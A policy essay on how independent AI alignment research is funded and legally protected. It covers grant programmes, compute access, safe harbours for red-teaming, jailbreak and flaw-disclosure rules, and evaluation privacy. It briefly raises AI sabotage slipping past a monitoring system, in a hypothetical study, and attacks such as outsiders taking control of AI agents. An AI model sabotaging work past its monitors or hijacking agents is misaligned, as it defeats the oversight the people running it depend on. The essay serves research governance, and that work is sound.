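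Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average was £450,000. Recipients can also ask for computing, mainly from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The institute offered up to £5 million worth of computing at the launch, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Start-ups may get venture capital instead of a grant, in return for a share of the company.

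The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's researchers scored short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They spent several weeks helping those applicants improve their plans. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, because researchers who have coached applicants may want them to win. Sixty projects received funding, about 7% of all applications.

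The institute highlighted three of them:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget, a choice that no employer has with human staff.
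- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Ordinary optimisers may settle on any of many solutions, and nobody can easily predict which. The new one should follow a known probability distribution, which might help researchers steer training towards safer results.

### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund can afford.

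The timing supports OpenAI, because applicants could hardly have tailored their proposals to a funder they didn't know about. Full applications were due in October 2025, and the company's role became public the following February, when the institute announced the grants. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had also asked publicly for more money, writing on Bluesky that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The new backers contributed £12 million between them.

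The fund's written rules are less reassuring. They come from the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and *Our priority research areas*.

| Possible influence | Documented safeguard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | The institute writes the research priorities | It suggests lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood as sources of ideas |
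| Choice of projects | An independent panel assesses full proposals, and reviewers must consider conflicts of interest | Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria |
| Publication | Recipients own what they produce | Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project |
| Use of the results | The project's licence is not exclusive | The licence is free and transferable to others, which could include companies |

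The rule on scoring matters most because expert review protects against bad research but does not stop a funder from choosing the good research that suits it. Suppose 60 vetted proposals are awaiting funding, 15 of them would test the safeguards of existing products, and a developer's contribution will pay for 12 more projects. If a neutral panel picks 12 at random, about three will test safeguards. If the developer picks, it can choose 12 good projects, none of which test safeguards.

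OpenAI's statement implies that it did not use this power. Anthropic and AWS were already backers when the institute published the rule, and the guidance does not require funders to disclose whether they score applications. The institute could make this clear by publishing each funder's role in the decisions. It could also promise every grantee the right to publish, with only a short delay allowed for security reasons. It currently tells applicants to check any requirements with the funder before they release results.

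The fund's advisers have industry ties too. The AI Security Institute lists seven experts who guide the fund's direction and research focus. One is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, but the institute lists only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. Bengio is also an adviser, and his nonprofit, LawZero, received a grant. These are conflicts of interest, though the advisers do not appear to choose the grants. Applicants could see how the institute handled these conflicts if it published a list of who withdrew from which decisions.

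OpenAI may have more influence over later rounds than it had over this one. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund could have supported about 12 fewer projects of average size. The institute also needs the company's cooperation to test unreleased models, so it has another reason to avoid annoying OpenAI. If OpenAI committed to pay a fixed sum every year for five years, whatever the grantees found, that would remove much of the financial reason.

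OpenAI also says that developers are well placed for research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, while independent teams should explore theory and unusual ideas that may not fit any company's plans. The three projects the institute highlighted broadly match this division, and none of them examines how a developer behaves. If most outside researchers accepted the division, few people without a stake in the products would test them, which would be an agenda effect.

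But some researchers prefer theory for their own reasons. Irving and several colleagues left the institute in 2026 to found Sequent, a non-profit that concentrates on theory because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves very hard, and argue that "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

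### Grants from the developers themselves

In December 2023 OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. University groups, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI set the topics and chose the recipients. About five months later it broke up the team whose research agenda the grants supported.

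Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people to do safety research for several months and gives them a computing budget and a mentor from Anthropic's staff. Fellows learn from people who work on the newest models, and their findings can reach those people quickly. The fellowship can also lead to a job at Anthropic, which gives fellows a reason to choose projects their mentors will like.

The AI Safety Fund falls between these programmes and the Alignment Project in its independence from AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, first administered the fund. The forum took over in 2025, after Meridian closed. No single developer controls the fund, but the forum's members share an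 interest in avoiding research that would embarrass all of them.

A university team might want to show that a monitoring system built by Halden AI, a fictional company, misses most attempts at sabotage. If Halden runs the grant programme, the engineers who built the system may advise on whether to fund the study. If an industry body runs the programme, Halden's competitors may also hesitate to fund the study, because their own systems could be tested next. A government panel has less reason to refuse, so the Alignment Project is the best of the three for this team, as long as Halden can't score the application separately.

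Developer grants are still useful because a company can decide quickly, explain its systems and supply unreleased models. A student with no other offer is better off with a fellowship from Anthropic than with nothing, and a good paper on a method for detecting deception is valuable whoever paid for it. These grants become a danger when they are the only ones available.

### What £1 million buys

Suppose a university group and a developer each spend £1 million on a two-year alignment project. The prices in this example are invented but plausible. A university researcher costs £60,000 a year, including pension and tax, and a company researcher costs £350,000, including shares. Both organisations add 20% for overheads, which the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim without further documents. The university rents AI chips at £2 an hour, while the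 company pays £1 because it buys in bulk.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of researchers over two years | £720,000 | £840,000 |
| Money left for computing | £280,000 | £160,000 |
| Hours on one chip | 140,000 | 160,000 |

The university gets five people for the price of one, and about 140,000 chip-hours of computing, enough to keep eight chips running for two years. This is plenty for mathematics and many experiments on small models, but a developer with 100,000 chips would use the same amount in 84 minutes. No grant of this size could pay for an experiment on the scale of a leading model's training run.

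If a public computing centre gave the university group free use of the chips it needs, the group could use the £280,000 to hire almost two more researchers. Public computing therefore helps even a group that never needs a very large machine.

### Public computers

In 2023 a US federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a shared National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing, data and software. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using existing government machines and donations from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the social effects of AI.

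The pilot has given many academics computing they could not otherwise afford, but its reliance on donations recreates some of the dependence on companies that it should remove. A company can decline to renew its credits, and researchers who build their work around its models may find it hard to switch. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a permanent operations centre. Members of Congress have proposed the CREATE AI Act, which would make the resource permanent.

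California's plan, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. SB 53, the state law that also protects some AI whistleblowers, calls for a group of experts to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. Their report is due by 1 January 2027. The law provides no chips, and its CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced AI chips. That is about 5% of the number Transformer estimated for training a leading model in 2025, and alignment researchers would have to share the machine with researchers in medicine, climate science and other fields. If they got a tenth of it, they would have about 545 chips, enough for almost 70 groups like the one in the example above, which needs eight. That would not let any of the groups train a model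 to rival a developer's.

Chips also can't replace access to the best models. Sequent (since renamed Resolution) plans no large training runs. It wants computing for small and medium experiments, and a very large number of tokens from leading models so that AI can do part of the research. It would normally have to get those tokens from the companies whose methods it hopes to improve on. Sequent also expects that developers will withhold some of their newest models from groups without strong security, or may not be free to share them at all. A large organisation can afford this security more easily than a professor with two students, because it can spread the cost over many projects.

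The Alignment Project offers credits for using companies' models as well as for cloud computing, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The credits cover the cost of using the models, but researchers still need the companies' permission. The credits would be more useful if the developers that back the fund also promised not to cut off a grantee for publishing an unwelcome result.

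### Why researchers leave universities

Universities were losing AI researchers long before alignment became a large field. Stanford University's annual AI Index reported in 2024 that about 41% of people with new AI doctorates from North American universities went into industry in 2011, and a similar share stayed in academia. By 2022, about 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. These figures cover all of AI and don't show how many people chose industry for money rather than for better computing or more interesting problems.

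Pay is probably a large part of it. In the worked example, a company researcher earns almost six times as much as a university one, and METR has had to offer high salaries to compete. A university can't match these salaries without paying its AI researchers several times as much as their colleagues in other departments.

Resolution's funding shows how much money it now takes to build a large research group outside the AI companies. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the full grant is more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It will pay well above academic and non-profit norms but won't match the value of the shares that AI companies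 give their staff.

Some of those people will come from universities and government. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, had given up a tenured university post to work on alignment, and others had worked in the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Their departure doesn't reduce independent research, since Resolution is outside the companies. But the institute has lost people who knew how to choose alignment projects, and Resolution will at first depend entirely on one funder, whose main donors have also put Anthropic shares into a non-profit.

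The founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that their hiring may worsen the shortage for other organisations. They don't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. The Alignment Project will not fill that gap either, because it does not fund training courses or full four-year doctorates. It can pay a doctoral student for work on a funded project, but the recommended project length is 6 to 24 months.

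A government that wanted more alignment researchers in ten years would have to fund students as well as projects. At an assumed cost of £35,000 a year each, £1 million would support seven doctoral students for four years. Some would later join developers, but even they would have spent four years choosing research questions without a company's approval.

### Foundation money for civil society

Many groups that scrutinise AI do no alignment research. A trade union may study how software sets workers' shifts, and a civil rights group may investigate automated decisions about welfare. These groups need lawyers, organisers and investigators more than computing power, and they have little chance of a grant from a fund for alignment research.

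The largest commitment to this kind of work comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. In October 2025 its members pledged $500 million over five years for projects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The members include the MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and Omidyar Network. Some of the money goes through a common fund, which was due to start making grants in 2026, and members give the rest themselves under the same broad aims. The $500 million therefore combines pledges by separate foundations and is not the budget of one new organisation.

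Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, nearly three times the Alignment Project's first round. It could support work that companies have little reason to fund, including studies of how products affect people after release. The foundations also have their own priorities, and an applicant who thinks AI is mostly beneficial might have trouble getting funded. A charity that depends on the foundations is free of the developers' influence but still needs its funders' approval. Having ten funders helps if they don't all follow the same advice, because a group rejected by one can apply to another.

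### Politics, delay and duplication

A public funder may also want a particular answer. The British government hopes that AI will bring growth and better public services. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it. A minister who funds research to increase trust may be disappointed by a study showing that people should trust AI less.

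Political priorities have already changed the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would have been less interested in research on those subjects, however good it was.

The independent panel gives the Alignment Project some protection from ministers, and the programme's backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia. There is no sign that a politician chose or rejected a project. A government's interests also differ from a developer's. A government wants its citizens to use AI safely, and a disaster would harm it even if a foreign company were responsible. Researchers' independence is safest when they can get money from several governments, foundations and companies, since these are unlikely to all object to the same finding.

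The complaint about speed is partly fair. The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and announced its grants on 20 February 2026, almost 30 weeks later. Resolution got its $160 million from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation. But Coefficient had one proposal from well-known researchers, while the institute had more than 800 from around the world. Assessing strangers fairly takes longer than backing people a funder already trusts, but it gives newcomers a chance.

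Uncertainty about the next round may do more damage than the 30 weeks did. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute has since closed applications and says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Its existing schemes are smaller. The institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays up to £200,000 per project. Few people will leave a secure job for a two-year grant if they cannot tell whether another will follow. Payment in arrears makes this harder for small non-profits, which have to pay their staff first and claim the money back each month.

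Some critics might also ask why the public should pay for alignment research that developers need anyway. Companies have their own reasons to do part of this work, and free results save them money. The Alignment Project can reduce spending on work they would do anyway by favouring subjects that companies neglect. It also asks for original work, which helps, though an original method may still save a developer millions.

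Repeating a company's work is sometimes worthwhile, however. The Health Effects Institute had outsiders repeat Harvard's pollution study, and the result became far more convincing when they confirmed it. Having a second team test whether a developer's monitoring works is useful for the same reason, even if the team uses the same method. But an outside group wastes money when it spends a year on an idea that a developer has already tried and found useless, and only the developer can prevent this, by publishing its failures.

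## Legal protection and access for independent researchers

Evaluators such as METR have contracts that permit them to test AI models. Other researchers, even those with grants to pay for model use, have to accept the developer's terms of service, which may forbid the tests that would reveal a model's faults.

### Terms that forbid testing

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as asking it for help with fraud. A researcher who wants to measure how often the model gives such help has to ask for it, which breaks the policy. The developer may then close her account or sue her.

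Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

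Researchers can lose far more working time to an account ban than they would spend on one study. Suppose all eight members of a laboratory depend on one account with the fictional developer Halden AI, and a ban would stop their work for three months. Together they would lose 24 months of work. Even a 10% risk of a ban means an expected loss of 2.4 months, more than a two-month study would take.

Lawsuits are a less likely but more frightening threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and a section of copyright law lets them sue people who bypass technical locks. How either law applies to testing an AI model is uncertain. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research on its model was hacking.

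Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that such worries pushed people towards milder subjects, which would be an agenda effect. The evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up. OpenAI's enforcement was also often lax.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who test a product in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, and set out what researchers should do in return:

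- **The legal promise.** The company will not sue or threaten researchers who follow its published rules. It treats their work as authorised and waives any terms that forbid it. If someone else sues, the company will make known that the research was in good faith.
- **The technical promise.** The company will make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and will not limit research because it might harm the company's interests. It offers independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeal against suspensions, and restores accounts it has wrongly closed.
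- **The researchers' duties.** They test only the systems that the rules cover, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They don't disrupt the service, harm users or seek out other people's data. If they come across such data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

Promises of legal protection do little for researchers if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, even for ordinary security research. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard that a researcher could defend in court.

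No company can promise immunity from prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law, but that policy doesn't clearly cover all AI safety research. Producing some kinds of material is a crime even in a test.

The technical promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal may send a model the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or public bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The company would then no longer decide which researchers to approve, but those without a well-known institution might struggle to get approval. Alternatively, anyone could appeal after a suspension, but they would have no account while they waited.

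### What companies have adopted

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, two companies had adopted parts of the proposal by the time it was published. OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the limits of that protection were unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests but made no explicit legal promise.

Other companies have offered help without the same protection. Anthropic gave safety researchers about $1,000 in free use of its models, but its standard usage policies still applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a template for companies that want to protect AI research. The template includes most of the legal promise, including an exemption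 from restrictive terms. In its announcement, HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted the template.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme in March that pays for reports of some safety problems, such as an outsider taking control of a customer's AI agent. The programme excludes most failures of the model's content safeguards. OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for some of these failures, including those involving biological risks, and researchers must apply to take part.

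In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal route for reporting safeguard failures. For failures involving weapons of mass destruction, both required confidentiality agreements that prevented researchers from publishing without consent, even after the company had fixed the problem. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported such failures, so they know the process well but would benefit from better terms.

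Anthropic's newer cybersecurity programme is much more open. Anyone can report a problem without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic created the programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to the company's Fable 5 model over a safeguard failure. If Anthropic can accept these terms for cybersecurity, it should be able to let researchers in other fields at least say that they found a problem and whether the company fixed it.

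### Getting a report to the right company

A flaw found in one model often exists in others, because developers train their models in similar ways. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that there were no settled rules about whom to inform when a flaw also affects companies that build products on a model, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws in AI systems. A researcher would complete a standard report that names the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and says how often it occurs. Each developer would run a reporting programme with a safe harbour. A central office would pass the report to every affected company and agree on a date for telling the public.

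Their colleagues have since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper's own form has six required fields and produces one report for many recipients. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

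A better form doesn't oblige anyone to act on a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company may even prefer not to acknowledge one, since a record that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Legislators could change that incentive by requiring developers to acknowledge serious reports within a fixed time.

### How social media researchers lost their tools

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through automated connections to their platforms, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and said their data collection threatened users' privacy. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how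 posts spread, in August 2024 and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use.

Some of these decisions had ordinary business reasons, since X wanted to charge for its data. But X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

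### A legal claim to data in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a claim that doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these companies' non-public data:

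1. The researcher describes the data she needs, the risk to society she wants to study and how she will protect the data. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work.
2. She applies through an EU website to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland. She can also go through her own country's regulator, which gives a first opinion.
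3. The regulator where the platform is based decides whether to approve her and the project. It normally has 80 working days. If it agrees, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
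5. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. The researcher then gets the data under set conditions, perhaps on a secure computer she can't copy from, and must publish her results free of charge.

The platform does not judge the research question, but the process is slow. An application submitted on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for the regulator's decision, and the platform would have received the request only after that. A researcher studying an election would need to apply long before the campaign.

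The clearest early results concern public data, which researchers and non-profit groups can request directly from a platform under a separate part of Article 40. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data automatically, so the decision shows that a law can override such terms.

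Article 40 could apply to some AI products. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Once the Commission designates a service, researchers can ask for data on how it affects the public, but they can't demand to test an unreleased model.

### What the EU AI Act offers

The EU AI Act gives outside researchers no similar right to test a model for their own studies. It lets the AI Office demand access to a model for its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to help. A panel of scientists can also warn the Office about a danger. Developers send their reports of serious incidents to regulators rather than to outside researchers.

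The Act's voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days.

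Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Its safe harbour is the strongest that several large developers have accepted, but it protects only evaluators whom the developer has selected, so a student who tests a public chatbot without applying isn't covered. The developer must publish its selection criteria, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

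A company can also put legal pressure on critics who never test its products. In 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure. During the lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it or its plans.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked about its funding and its contacts with journalists and congressional offices.

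Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a court brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk, and called such subpoenas normal in a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics, and noted that SB 53 had nothing to do with the suit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

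OpenAI could fairly ask who funded the seven groups. Musk had been a major donor to one of them, the Future of Life Institute, and a group that joins a court case should expect questions about its backers. But OpenAI could have limited its requests to records of payments from Musk and messages with his lawyers. A group's conversations with legislators about a state law could reveal a great deal about its political plans, while adding little about who paid for a court brief.

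The cost is also harder for small groups to bear. If answering a subpoena takes 60 hours of a lawyer's time at $800 an hour, it costs $48,000, or 16% of a $300,000 annual budget. US court rules forbid subpoenas that impose an undue burden, but a small group may have to pay a lawyer to make that argument. Judges could reduce the pressure by making the company pay these costs when its demands are much too broad.

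### Protecting secrets on both sides

Companies' security objection is strongest when a researcher wants to publish exactly how a safeguard failed. A 90-day delay before publication works well for an ordinary software bug, which the company can usually fix in that time. Fixing an AI model may take longer. Google has said that it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right answer for safeguard failures because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The longer repair time is a reason to keep a dangerous method secret for longer, but not to refuse reports of it or hide that the problem exists.

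A safe harbour also gives criminals little they don't already have, since they can open accounts under false names and ignore the terms. A university researcher who publishes under her own name can't work that way. Companies could still ban anyone who breaks the research rules.

Privacy matters most when researchers want records of real conversations, which may contain medical details or confessions. Removing names may not be enough, because what remains can still identify the writer. Researchers could use a secure computer of the kind Article 40 allows to count and compare conversations without taking copies away.

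The trade secrets argument is weak for tests of a public chatbot, where the researcher sees only what any customer could see, but much stronger for access to the model's internal workings or training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need secrecy, to keep their test questions out of the developer's training data. Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public gets, since a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one.

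Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an identification number that reveals nothing about its design. They also discuss solutions based on cryptography and special hardware. For example, Halden and an evaluator could load the encrypted model and encrypted questions into a sealed part of a chip, which would run the test and release only the scores. The chip could also compute a digital fingerprint of the model file, which would change if Halden altered the model. An auditor could later compare this fingerprint with that of the version on sale.

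Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the software that runs the test. The method suits a fixed set of questions with clear right answers. It is less useful to an investigator who has to read a strange answer, not just see a score, before deciding what to ask next. She would still need a confidentiality agreement, preferably one that lets her publish her conclusions.
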